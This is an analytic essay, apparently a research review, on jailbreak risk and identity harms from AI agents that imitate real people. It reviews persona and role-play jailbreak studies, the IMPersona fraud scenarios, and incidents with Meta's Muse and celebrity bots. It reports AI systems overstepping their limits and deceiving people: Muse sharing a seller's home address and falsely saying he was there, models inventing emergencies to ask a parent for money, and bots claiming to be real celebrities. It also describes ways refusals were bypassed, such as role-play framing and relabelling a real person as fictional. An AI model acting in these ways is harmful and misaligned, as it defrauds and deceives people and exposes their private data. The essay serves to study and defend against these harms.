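Kreutner and colleagues also had a model rewrite the speeches the imitations read so that they argued the opposite side, then repeated the votes. Imitations of members from far-left and far-right groups voted against proposals much more often, while the votes of imitated centrists hardly changed. Anyone who controls what an agent reads could therefore change some of the opinions it expresses in a politician's name, without asking for forbidden content.

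*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) shows how people use fabricated statements by politicians, although it concerns AI-made media and not manipulated agents. It examined 112 fact checks that the charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. In 58 of them, the content misrepresented the actions or views of prominent politicians, and 21 concerned Keir Starmer, who was then prime minister. Many clips imitated his voice to announce measures that didn't exist, such as a limit of two flights a year. Few people would have had a reason to believe the same announcement from an unknown voice.

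Viewers couldn't talk to these clips, and only two of the 112 items were text from a chatbot. Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in just 33 cases, and some of the voices may have belonged to human impressionists. Fact checkers also choose claims that seem worth checking, so the figures don't show how common such fakes are. The study does show that people repeatedly borrowed one man's identity to make invented policies believable.

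A fake can have an effect without reaching many people. A false claim that a Conservative MP was defecting to Reform UK came up at Prime Minister's Questions, though the AI-made content had only about 2,000 views. In a fraud that used the financial expert Martin Lewis, a fake article claimed that police had arrested him for encouraging people to use a cryptocurrency platform, and some readers' comments suggested they intended to sign up.

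### Why jailbreak benchmarks can miss identity harms

Standard jailbreak benchmarks include only requests that a model should refuse, and a request to write a text asking someone's mother for £200 isn't one of them. A digital twin of her son could therefore have an attack success rate of 0% on these benchmarks and still be very useful to someone trying to defraud her.

Benchmarks also tend to leave out the personal material that makes an imitation risky. Guo and colleagues, who study assistants with memory, note that standard safety tests rest on the assumption that the request alone reveals what the user intends, and give the model no personal history. A model tested this way has no private archive, so it can't reveal anything from one. A judge who reads only the response also can't know whether the recipient will think a relative wrote it.

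*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, supports this criticism with real cases. It finds that checking whether a model writes harmful text or fails under attack is not enough, because the dominant patterns of harm involve how people deploy and misuse these systems. Children were often harmed as the subjects of content, not only as users. A test that involves only a user and a model leaves out such victims.

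Models do poorly when safety tests require them to refuse impersonation. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, wrote ten safety policies and tested 20 commercial models with 25 prompts per policy. The average safety score was 95.7% for misinformation but only 24.3% for privacy and impersonation, which means the models broke that policy about three times out of four.

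That policy was very strict. It banned all help with impersonation without "explicit, verifiable consent" and any content falsely attributed to a real person, so a harmless parody might well break it. The models date from 2025, and the scoring software came from Contreras's own company. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that chatbots often handle requests involving someone's identity like any other request. This supports the view that nobody has to defeat a safeguard, but it also means that a fraudster may not need an imitation agent.

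A benchmark for identity harms would have to consider the audience as well as the text. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues ask whether a claim creates a substantially false impression, whether enough people believe it, and whether those people have the means and motive to act on it. By these criteria, 66 of the 112 items had little or no potential to cause a specific harm, including 24 that too few people believed. A benchmark that counted every false statement in a real person's voice as harmful would exaggerate the danger.

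### Where the view works and where it doesn't

The fourth view explains fraud and false attribution well, but it is of little use for dangerous instructions. An agent could disclose that it is an AI, imitate a willing volunteer and still give a user working malware. For this kind of content, the attack success rate is the right measure, and the persona matters only if it changes that rate.

The view can also overstate how much identity harms depend on imitation agents. The people who faked Starmer's announcements needed only recordings. An agent can also reply, which a recording can't. If the mother asks where he lost his wallet, her son's digital twin can invent a café and mention the friend he was meeting there.

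Sometimes the harm requires both a jailbreak and a borrowed identity. For example, a politician's campaign might run an official digital twin and tell it to discuss only the manifesto. Someone could then jailbreak it into praising a dictator and publish the screenshot. The remark would be newsworthy only because of the politician's name, and unusually credible because it came from the campaign's own website. The politician's consent to the twin doesn't prevent this. Olteanu and colleagues give the example of an actor who might accept a simulation that adjusts a film scene, but not one that endorses a political candidate.

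Protection against identity harms therefore depends more on who controls the imitation than on what the model refuses to write. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest letting people file claims of "identity infringement", modelled on American copyright takedown notices, to have unauthorised clones removed. That could work against a clone on a public website, but it would be much less effective against one that a fraudster runs on a private computer, because the person imitated wouldn't know it existed or where to send the notice.

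## How much of the effect comes from the persona

For content that is harmful no matter who says it, the first three views disagree about one number, d, which is the change that a persona makes to the attack success rate. Much of the evidence so far can't show how large d is, because it doesn't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the attack. Shah and colleagues used the persona as the attack, and Deshpande and colleagues didn't attempt any jailbreaks.

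### Four measurements

To separate the persona's effect from the attack's, a tester needs to measure how often the same underlying model complies with harmful requests under four conditions: with neither the persona nor the attack, with only the persona, with only the attack, and with both.

| | Plain requests | Attacked requests | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
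| Imitation on the same model | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

The imitation's extra vulnerability to attack is

(30 − 5) − (10 − 2) = 17 percentage points

Under attack, the imitation complies 20 percentage points more often than the chatbot, and this difference is d in the earlier formula. The gap is three points when people simply ask, without any attack. A defence that recognises known jailbreaks might remove some of the other 17 points, but not those three.

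Ratios give a different and less reliable comparison. In the example, the attack multiplies the chatbot's rate by five and the imitation's by six, so the two look about equally vulnerable. If the chatbot's rate without the attack were 0.2% instead of 2%, the attack would multiply it by 50, and the chatbot would look far more vulnerable than the imitation. Yet attacks would still succeed 10% of the time on the chatbot and 30% on the imitation. In a test of 500 requests, a rate of 0.2% is a single harmful answer, so one more would double the rate and halve the ratio.

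The same thing happens with real data. In experiments by Guo, Guo and colleagues on assistants with memory, one user's memories raised the attack success rate on a standard set of requests from 1.4% to 5.8%. That is a relative increase of 314%, but a rise of only 4.4 percentage points. The largest relative increase in their main results was smaller, at 243.7%, but it was a rise of 21.9 percentage points.

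Percentage points can also understate a persona's effect when compliance is already high. If a model already complies with 98% of attacked requests, a persona can add at most two points, however much it weakens the model. It is therefore best to publish all four rates.

Small tests are another problem. Many jailbreak studies use 50 requests. With 50 in each of the four measurements, the 17 points in the example would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so the result would barely differ from zero. With 500 requests, the margin would be about five points. (These margins treat the four measurements as independent. Using the same requests throughout, as a tester should, would usually narrow them.)

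The chatbot and the imitation must also have the same tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 12% in chat, but 74% when it controlled a web browser and the tester made plain requests. If an imitation can browse or send email and the chatbot can't, a difference that large could have nothing to do with the persona. Testers must also make the same number of attempts on each. Nguyen and colleagues apply this rule to plain requests too, letting the model answer the unchanged request several times before they credit an attack with any effect.

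### The same attacks with and without a persona

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, come closest to making this comparison. They tested seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 50 harmful requests, using three automated attacks. They prepared each attack against the model without a persona, then sent the same text to the same model with one of five personality descriptions in its system prompt. Each description emphasised one of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Without an attack, none of the models complied with any of the requests, with or without a persona, so the extra vulnerability is the difference between the attack success rates with and without the persona.

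In the most striking result, one attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 2% of the time without a persona and 58% with the conscientious persona. But personas could also protect a model. A different attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 54% of the time without a persona and 2% with the agreeable persona.

The full results cover 105 combinations of model, attack and persona. The persona raised the attack success rate in 52 of them, lowered it in 33 and made no difference in 20. The average rate was 37.8% without a persona and 38.2% with one, so the average d was almost zero, as the inheritance argument predicts. But that average is of little use to someone running a particular agent, because the effect of a single persona ranged from a rise of 56 percentage points to a fall of 52.

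The average probably understates the danger, because the researchers tuned the attacks to the model without a persona, while someone attacking an imitation would tune the attack to the imitation. But the rise from 2% to 58% seems to depend on which harmful requests were used. When Park, Kim and colleagues repeated that attack on Llama-2-7B with two other sets of requests, it never succeeded, with or without a persona.

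The wording of a persona matters too. With the agreeable persona, 6% of attacks on Llama-2-13B succeeded, compared with 14% without a persona, so agreeableness seemed to protect the model. A language model then paraphrased the persona description ten times, keeping the meaning. Across these versions, an average of 18.4% of attacks succeeded, slightly more than without a persona. A builder who tests one version of a persona prompt therefore can't assume the result will hold after an edit.

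The study also tested 15 job roles from a public collection of prompts, including an executive assistant, a wildlife narrator and several kinds of software engineer. On Llama-2-7B, every role raised the attack success rate, from 2% without a role to between 10% and 86%. On Llama-2-13B, the rate ranged from 4% to 64% depending on the role, compared with 14% without one. A philosophy tutor was the most vulnerable role on Llama-2-13B but one of the safer ones on Llama-2-7B.

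If 15 unrelated roles all weaken a model, the cause may be the unfamiliar system prompt rather than the character it describes. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychology experiments run on language models, has the same problem. Each of the two personas it tested sharply reduced refusals in a socially sensitive experiment, but any assigned identity might have done so. The paper suggests testing a persona with no personality, such as a bare name. For an imitation agent, a good control would be a neutral document as long as the interview or the old messages. If that raised the attack success rate as much as the personal material did, the imitation itself wouldn't be the cause.

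### What role-play changes inside the model

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) investigated why role-play defeats refusals. They used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3) and 920 harmful requests from two standard benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. They placed each request in each of four role-play framings, which cast the model as a professional such as an academic or military analyst but left the harmful request in plain view. They also wrote a harmless counterpart to each request with the same topic, form and requested output.

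Models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of plain requests, depending on the model and benchmark. Under role-play, refusal rates fell to between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the four framings.

For three of the models, the plain requests came with a standard system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant. The role-play prompts added a persona but also dropped that message. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so it had none in either case, and its refusal rate still fell from 52.7% to 4.2% on AdvBench and from 41.0% to 5.9% on HarmBench. Losing the system message therefore can't explain the whole effect.

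Gemma's refusal rates for plain requests look oddly low for a model with safety training. They come from a program that identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a separate set of Gemma's answers, covering about half of the AdvBench requests, a language model classed 98.8% of the answers to plain requests as refusals. The lower end of the 41.0–99.4% range may therefore reflect the scoring more than the models' behavior, but the drop under role-play is large either way.

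To see what happens inside the model, the researchers averaged its activations (the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt) over the harmful requests, did the same for the harmless counterparts, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a signal that separates harmful from harmless requests. They measured it in two places, at the words of the request and at the markers just before the model begins its answer, and compared its strength under role-play with its strength for plain requests:

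score = ⟨δ, r⟩ ÷ ‖r‖²

Here r is the signal for plain requests and δ is the signal under role-play. A score of 1 means the signal is as strong in its original direction as without role-play, and 0 means nothing is left in that direction. *Harmfulness retention* is the score at the request, and *refusal transfer* is the score at the start of the answer. The table gives the range across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 for requests that the models refused without role-play.

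| Benchmark and outcome under role-play | Harmfulness retention | Refusal transfer |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, no longer refused | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, still refused | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, no longer refused | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench, still refused | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

Under role-play, most of the model's harm signal is still present at the request, whether or not the model then refuses. But the signal has largely faded by the start of the answer, and it has faded most in the cases where the refusal disappears. Qwen3 shows the same fading, with refusal transfer below 0.1 on both benchmarks, but it refused nothing under role-play, so there were no refusals to compare. Chowdhury and colleagues call the proposed link between the request and the start of the answer the "safety relay".

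Part of the contrast between the two places arises because these models read from left to right, so instructions that come after a request can't change the numbers the model has already computed for it. It is more informative to compare cases where the model still refused with cases where it no longer did, measuring both at the start of the answer.

To test whether the faded signal causes the compliance, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and added the missing signal back just before the answer. In Llama, the best version of this repair restored every lost refusal under all four framings and on both benchmarks. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, it restored between 71% and 100% of them, depending on the framing. In Qwen3, the repair's effect was erratic, raising refusals on AdvBench by 99.2 points under one framing and 0.2 points under another. Removing the signal from plain requests made the models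 refuse less.

These are the best results from many attempts, and the researchers built and tested each repair on the same requests, so the percentages probably overstate how well the repairs work. The results are still good evidence that the signal influences refusal, but they don't amount to a usable defence. In later experiments, the researchers tested related edits on requests they hadn't used to build them, although most of those requests had appeared in their earlier analyses. An edit that cancelled the scenario's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

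A model that stops refusing harmful requests may start refusing again later in the same conversation. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of insider information, and it answered several unethical requests. Ordinary requests for explanations then moved it back towards its usual assistant character, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the runs. An agent that imitates a real person also gets ordinary questions between any harmful ones, but its persona prompt stays in place throughout.

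### Separating the persona from the rest of the framing

Each of the four framings had three parts: an opening persona with a description of its assignment, a scenario surrounding the request, and closing instructions that set out the task, the rules and the form of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of these parts on 457 of the requests. They kept the system message the same throughout, which avoids the flaw in the earlier comparison. The table shows the main results, averaged over the four models.

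| Part added | What the prompt already contained | Rise in harmful compliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Scenario and closing instructions | 12.4 points | 10.8–14.0 |
| Scenario | Closing instructions, no persona | 38.4 points | 36.8–40.1 |
| Closing instructions | Scenario, no persona | 53.7 points | 51.9–55.4 |

Each row starts from a different prompt, so the rows can't be read as shares of one total that make the persona responsible for about an eighth. They add up to 104.5 points, and a rate can't rise by more than 100. The scenario and the closing instructions work much better together than apart, and both of their rows include that joint effect. The persona comes last, when the models already comply with most requests, so the rate has less room to rise.

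The rates for all eight combinations show how much depends on what else is in the prompt. These figures leave out Qwen3.

| Parts in the prompt | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Persona | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 19.3% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% |
| All three | 80.2% |

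The persona adds less than four points on its own, 31.2 when the scenario is already there, 24.5 when the closing instructions are, and 14.4 when both are. One way to get a single figure is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each part's contribution over all six orders in which the three parts could be added. By this measure, the persona accounts for about 15 of the 66 points between the first row and the last, or a little under a quarter of the effect. The scenario accounts for about 24 points and the closing instructions for about 27.

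For an imitation agent, though, the order isn't arbitrary. The builder puts the persona in place, and an attacker adds the rest later. If we treat the scenario as the attack, the four measurements give

(50.5 − 17.7) − (19.3 − 13.9) = 27.4 points

of extra vulnerability. Treating the closing instructions as the attack gives 20.7 points, and treating both together as the attack gives 10.6. So the persona helps a weak attack a great deal and a strong one much less, because a strong attack usually succeeds without it. This is the best support so far for the claim that a persona makes manipulation easier. It also suggests that a test using only powerful jailbreaks would underestimate the effect.

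The calculation probably overstates the persona's effect for an ordinary person's digital twin. The researchers wrote each persona to fit its scenario, and the persona text included an assignment, which may account for some of its effect. If an attacker gives a military scenario to a digital twin of a retired dentist, the persona doesn't fit the scenario.

The persona result is also the least secure of the three. The models that judged the answers marked 9,302 of 58,496 as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the effects if every uncertain or ambiguous judgment were wrong in the most damaging way. The effects of the scenario and the closing instructions would still be positive, but the persona's effect could be anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3 points. The narrow interval around 12.4 therefore understates the uncertainty. Still, errors that all point in one direction are very unlikely,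 so the wide range isn't a reason to think that the true effect is zero.

The effect also differs between models. When the researchers edited the models' internal numbers to undo what the persona had added to the other two parts, harmful compliance fell by 16.1 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, but hardly changed in the two Qwen models.

Refusal rates alone do not show all of these differences. The refusal rate was nearly the same with the persona and scenario (23.6%) as with the scenario and closing instructions (23.7%), but harmful compliance was 50.5% with the first combination and 65.8% with the second. With the persona, more of the answers were neither refusals nor useful to someone planning harm.

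### From professional roles to real people

None of the personas in these two studies was a named person. Chowdhury and colleagues chose roles in which a harmful request can pass for part of the job, and these are a poor match for most of the people someone might want to imitate. Park, Kim and colleagues used ordinary personality descriptions, but each covers a single trait in about a hundred words or fewer. Neither study shows what effect a persona built from a long interview or an archive of messages would have.

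The models were also small, and the only larger one refused more often. Under one of the role-play framings, Llama 3.1 70B refused 64.8% of AdvBench requests and complied with 34.2%, up from 2.5% when the requests were plain. The 8-billion-parameter version refused 8.5% under the same framing, though its responses were scored by a different method. One large model tested under one framing is only weak evidence that size helps. Letting a model reason before it answered made little difference, as Qwen3 still complied with about 90% of the requests under role-play with its reasoning mode on.

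No published study appears to have compared all four measurements for imitations of real people. Zhao and colleagues came closest. They fine-tuned models on ten characters, including Stephen Hawking, and measured refusals of plain requests and of jailbreaks before and after training.

Their main results report refusals rather than harmful compliance, and average Hawking's results with those of nine fictional characters. The results also come from fine-tuned models, so they may not apply to a persona set by a prompt. Nobody appears to have measured how basing a persona on a private person's interview or messages affects the success of a jailbreak.

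## What happened when imitations of real people were tested

There is no controlled comparison with chatbots, so the evidence on imitations of real people comes from one academic experiment and a series of incidents with commercial products. The experiment shows how convincing an imitation can be but covers manipulation only briefly. The incidents show what real products produced, but in several of them no manipulation was needed.

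### Twelve volunteers and their friends

In *IMPersona*, published in April 2025, researchers at Princeton built imitations of 12 people and tested them on 114 participants who already knew the person being imitated. In each round, a participant chatted by text for three minutes with either the real person or an imitation, then judged whether they had talked to a human or an AI. Participants knew what the study was about and learned the answer after every round. The researchers collected over 1,000 conversations.

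The researchers used a message only if everyone in the conversation had agreed. The volunteers processed their own archives, so nobody else saw the raw messages. During the tests, the volunteers controlled what their imitations sent.

The researchers put a sample of the person's chats in the prompts of three commercial models, and fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the person's messages. Most versions also had a retrieval memory. The pass rate is the share of conversations in which the participant judged the other side to be human.

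| System | Conversations | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 93 | 5.41% |
| o1, prompted | 90 | 12.50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 96 | 25.00% |
| Llama, 500 examples | 94 | 25.43% |
| Llama, 4,000 examples | 111 | 35.14% |
| Llama, full archive, no memory | 93 | 42.11% |
| Llama, full archive with memory | 108 | 44.44% |
| The real person | 285 | 70.53% |

Participants judged people they knew to be real in only 70.53% of conversations and took them for an AI in the rest, so they were evidently on their guard. The best imitation still fooled them in 44.44% of conversations. Somebody who isn't expecting an AI would probably be easier to fool. On the other hand, three minutes is a short time to notice that something is wrong.

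A model trained on 500 examples had about the same pass rate as the best prompted model. The paper says that it did better, but the two rates differ by less than half a point, and each has a standard error of about four points. The memory's apparent benefit of about two points is also too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence is stronger that a small open model trained on a full archive did much better than larger commercial models working from a prompt. The training cost less than $5 in computing.

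This matters for misuse because anyone can download that model and run it without a developer's filters or account monitoring.

Being close to the imitated person did little to help participants spot the imitation. The only significant predictors were how often they texted the person and how much experience they had with AI. Friends and siblings who rarely texted the person struggled. A relative who seldom gets a text from the person may therefore be nearly as vulnerable as a stranger to someone using an imitation to deceive.

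Some participants tried to expose the AI with jailbreaks or other well-known tricks. These were less effective than asking about something current, such as the Super Bowl half-time show or where the person was at that moment. Asking directly whether they were talking to an AI didn't work either, because the models stayed in character and deflected the question. These attempts are the study's only evidence about users attacking an imitation, and they are weak evidence because the participants wanted to unmask the agent, not obtain harmful content, and many relied on outdated tricks.

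### Asking the imitations to commit fraud

The Princeton researchers also tested whether the models would pose as someone else to get money. All the models, including those with explicit safety measures, "eventually" took part in scenarios such as inventing an emergency and asking for money to cover it.

Many of the models refused when the researchers directly told them to ask for money. But when the researchers supplied a handle for the payment app Venmo, the models asked for money without being told to. In the paper's example, an imitation running on Claude tells a parent about injuries from a car accident and asks for help with more than $2,000 in medical bills, working personal details into the story.

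Here the builders steered the model, and the intended victim was the person chatting with it, as in the lost-wallet fraud. This differs from a user jailbreaking a finished agent.

The result doesn't show how easily the models complied, because the paper gives no success rate or number of attempts. The word "eventually" could describe a model that complied once after many attempts or one that complied every time.

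The experiment also had no comparison with an ordinary chatbot, though the right comparison isn't obvious. An assistant with no persona has no mother or medical bills, so it has little reason to ask for money, even if its prompt includes payment details. A fairer control would be the same model playing an invented person with an equally detailed life. If it asked for money as often in that role, the cause would be role-play in general rather than the imitation of a real person.

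The result shows that refusing explicit requests for fraud isn't much protection. The models apparently recognised the fraud when someone described it, but not when it arose from a role and a payment handle. An output filter would also struggle to catch this, since a message asking a parent for help with a bill looks like thousands of honest ones.

The commercial models date from 2024 and are several generations old. Newer models may be better at noticing an implied fraud or better at carrying one out.

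### Muse and the performer who tested herself

Meta launched Muse in September 2026. *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes it as a free personal agent that connects to the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles and can plan trips, book tickets and make purchases. It shares its name with the image feature that Meta withdrew in July. Muse will play a real person if a user asks, using what it can find out about them, though it isn't built to imitate anyone in particular.

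Cole (2026) reports in *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* that Vanniall, an adult performer, tested Muse after fans told her they had "practised" talking to her with chatbots. She wanted to see what they might have experienced, so she posed as a fan hoping to meet Vanniall at a convention and asked Muse to play her.

Muse first summarised her public life, including her complaints about AI-generated versions of herself, and agreed to stay in character. It then refused an instruction to make the imitation never say no. Vanniall next suggested that Muse research what she does professionally and let the character consent on that basis. Muse refused again, writing, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay."

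After first refusing, Muse created a "fictional" version of her that was indistinguishable from the real one, and that version went along with every sexual advance. Cole repeated the test and got a similar result, as she mentions in *Meta Grants More Freedom to Chatbots Than Sex Workers (with Vanniall)*, a podcast from December.

The person imitated consented to the test, since she ran it herself with some help from others, but a fan who did the same thing would not have her consent. Cole describes the prompting as light, but doesn't report how many conversations the testers had or how often Muse refused. If Muse complied in only one of every hundred conversations, the chance that two testers who tried once each would both succeed is about 1 in 10,000. Getting the same result twice therefore makes a fluke unlikely, unless either tester tried many times.

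In one respect, the case goes against the idea that imitating a real person weakens refusals. Muse objected because Vanniall was real. Meta allows adults to have sexual conversations with Muse, so Muse might well have accepted the same request about an invented character. Her identity seems to have triggered a safeguard, which the user got round by relabelling the character as fictional without changing the details. A stronger safeguard would check whether the character still matches a real person, whatever the user calls it.

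The imitation was also inaccurate where it mattered most, because Muse copied Vanniall's public image but not her judgment. At a real event, she had turned down a fan who wouldn't take no for an answer, and he let go only when she mentioned calling security. A faithful imitation would also have refused, so greater fidelity would have made the output safer in this case.

According to the podcast page, Muse later admitted knowing that it had crossed a major line. This is weak evidence about why it complied, because chatbots confronted about their earlier behaviour often produce plausible admissions, whether or not these describe what happened inside the model.

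Meta had defended adult chat in Muse the month before, in replies to the magazine WIRED. According to *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026), one spokesperson said that adults can choose to have such conversations and that the company doesn't block what it regards as lawful adult behaviour. Another distinguished an adult's private chat with an AI from promoting sexual services on a social network. Both replies came before Vanniall's test and concerned sexual chat in general, so they don't show whether Meta thinks Muse should play a real person in this way.

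Muse's terms require users to be at least 18 and prohibit intimate images made without consent and violations of other people's privacy. It is unclear whether the terms cover the role-play Muse produced, because written role-play isn't an image and a user who draws only on public information may not be revealing anything private. If they don't, the model's refusals were the main safeguard against it.

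### Muse answering as its owner

In another incident, Muse spoke in a real person's name without any role-play. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, let it handle buyers' messages about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, reports that Muse agreed a price with a buyer named Usman and sent him an address in Toronto.

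Usman drove there with his wife and daughter and wrote that he had arrived. Muse answered, "yep I'm here!" Robb wasn't there and didn't know anyone was coming. Usman gave up after about 20 minutes. An hour later he received an apology, also in the first person, for getting "tied up". Usman told the Guardian he had believed throughout that he was talking to Robb.

As far as the reports show, Muse had no archive of Robb's old messages and made no special effort to copy his style. It didn't need to, because the messages came from his account and someone buying a keyboard from a stranger would know little about how the seller usually writes.

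Robb turned the feature on and entered his address as the pickup location, but says he never allowed Muse to give the address to buyers or accept low offers. Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had.

The agent, Muse, gave out a private address without anyone manipulating it. Usman asked ordinary questions and got the address, along with a false statement about where Robb was. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, Robb then told Muse to stop sharing the address and asked friends to test it, and Muse shared it again.

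### Celebrity voices and celebrity bots

The earlier incidents, from 2025, mostly involved famous people. In April that year, after hundreds of test conversations over several months, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's AI would hold sexual or romantic conversations with users who presented themselves as minors, sometimes in the voices of celebrities.

Startup Daily's *Meta’s celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minor* recounts the findings about two of the voices, wrestler and actor John Cena's and actor Kristen Bell's. In Bell's voice, the AI role-played a romance with a user it addressed as a 12-year-old. The actors had licensed their voices to Meta, but according to the Journal, the company had assured them it would keep their voices out of sexual conversations. Disney, whose characters were also involved, said it had never authorised such use and demanded that Meta stop.

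Meta responded that the Journal had manipulated the product and called the scenario manufactured. It said it had taken extra measures against people who spend hours pushing its products into extreme uses.

That defence looked weaker in August 2025, when the news agency Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbot behaviour. The Express Tribune's *Love, lies, and AI* recounts that the document, which ran to more than 200 pages, listed examples of romantic role-play with a minor as "acceptable". Meta removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. Zeteo quotes Meta spokesperson Andy Stone as saying they were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit sexualised role-play between adults and minors.

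The document makes it hard to treat the Journal's results simply as jailbreaks, though it doesn't prove that these rules caused the celebrity voices to behave as they did. If a company's written guidance accepts a kind of output, a tester may not have to bypass many safeguards to get it. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), the Stanford legal scholar Evelyn Douek distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces the content itself. When the content is in a celebrity's voice, the company also makes a real person appear to say something they never said.

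Later that month, Reuters reported on chatbots on Meta's platforms that imitated Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities without permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three. In several weeks of testing, the bots often insisted that they were the real celebrities and routinely made sexual advances. The reporters don't seem to have had to manipulate them into doing so. Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots shortly before the report came out.

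In September 2025, two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published a test of 50 Character.AI characters. Adult researchers using accounts registered to children talked to the characters for 50 hours and logged 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. Some of the characters imitated real celebrities, such as the actor Timothée Chalamet and the singer Chappell Roan, without their consent. The total includes interactions with fictional characters, so it doesn't show whether the imitations of real people behaved any worse.

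The clearest case of manipulation by users came from the video game *Fortnite*. In May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader that used an AI version of the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. Jones's family had agreed to the project. Players soon got the character to swear, and Epic said it had released a fix within half an hour. Vader is fictional, so only the voice belonged to a real person, but listeners heard that voice say things that neither Jones nor his family had approved.

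### The mother whose clone took her son's side

In a harmless case from August 2026, Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist who travels for work, built a chatbot clone of herself so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) reports that she gave it screenshots of her texts with her son, along with documents about her values and the family's rules.

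Baldeo's son asked her clone how to persuade her to let him hang out at a coffee shop in Chicago. It told him that she valued new experiences and wrote a rather generic pitch. Baldeo said she had been "manipulated by my own reasoning" and admired his ingenuity.

The son asked a fair question, and the agent answered it without being jailbroken. It was the person being imitated, not the agent, who came under pressure. An imitation that predicts how someone thinks can also help a user work out which arguments will persuade that person, and a fraudster could use it this way before approaching the real target. Vanniall's fans also seem to have used chatbots to rehearse.

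The clone's reported answer referred to Baldeo in the third person, so it was giving advice about her rather than standing in for her. A general chatbot could do much the same if the son pasted in the same texts and family rules, so the risk comes more from the personal material than from the imitated voice.

### Manipulation or normal operation

People had to defeat a safeguard in only some of the cases. The table counts a safeguard as defeated only if the product refused, or was meant to refuse, and someone got the output anyway.

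| Case | Consent of the person imitated | Who steered the output | Safeguard defeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud scenarios in IMPersona | Volunteers agreed to the study | The researchers | Often: many models refused the direct request |
| Muse playing Vanniall | She tested it herself | Vanniall, posing as a fan | Yes, by relabelling her as fictional |
| Muse answering for Robb | Partial, and its extent is in dispute | Nobody | No |
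| Meta's celebrity voices | Licensed, but not for this | Reporters posing as minors | Disputed |
| Unauthorised celebrity bots | None | Whoever made each bot | Apparently not |
| Celebrities on Character.AI | None | Adults posing as children | Unclear |
| Darth Vader in *Fortnite* | Given by Jones's family | Players | Yes |
| Baldeo's clone | She built it | Her son | No |

None of these cases includes a proper comparison with the same product without the imitation.

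Safeguards clearly failed under pressure in the tests of Muse as Vanniall and in *Fortnite*. Something similar happened in the Princeton experiment, although the builders applied the pressure there. Training the models to resist manipulation could help in these cases. It would not have helped Robb, whose agent was answering a polite customer. He needed a product that required his approval before giving out his address.

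The remedy for the unauthorised celebrity bots was to remove them. Meta had similarly withdrawn an earlier image feature three days after launch. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, the feature let others use photos from public accounts by default, and a reporter needed less than a minute to put a colleague's face on a pirate. The feature produced pictures rather than conversation, but its withdrawal shows how quickly a company can end a harm caused by its own design choice, whereas one jailbreak is usually followed by others.

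Meta described the Journal's tests as manipulation, but a critic could say the product did what its rules allowed, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which is right. One check is to make the same request directly at the start of a new conversation. If the product complies, there was no safeguard for the longer conversation to defeat.

### Why incidents can't give a rate

Calculating an attack success rate requires counting all the harmful requests people tried, including those that failed, and incident reports almost never include that count. Players who fail to make Darth Vader swear don't post the clip, and newspapers have little reason to write about a chatbot that refused.

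News stories about people misusing an imitation agent don't show how often such attempts succeed. Three stories could appear because ten people tried and three succeeded, a rate of 30%, or because 10,000 people tried, 100 succeeded and reporters heard about only three of them, a rate of 1%.

The number of news stories also depends on how many people use a product and how famous the imitated person is. *Fortnite* has millions of players, many of whom would enjoy making Vader swear, so even a very resistant character would probably have failed in public. A private person's clone could comply with every harmful request and never make the news. Fraud is especially likely to go unreported, because a victim who believes a message came from a relative doesn't know it came from an imitation.

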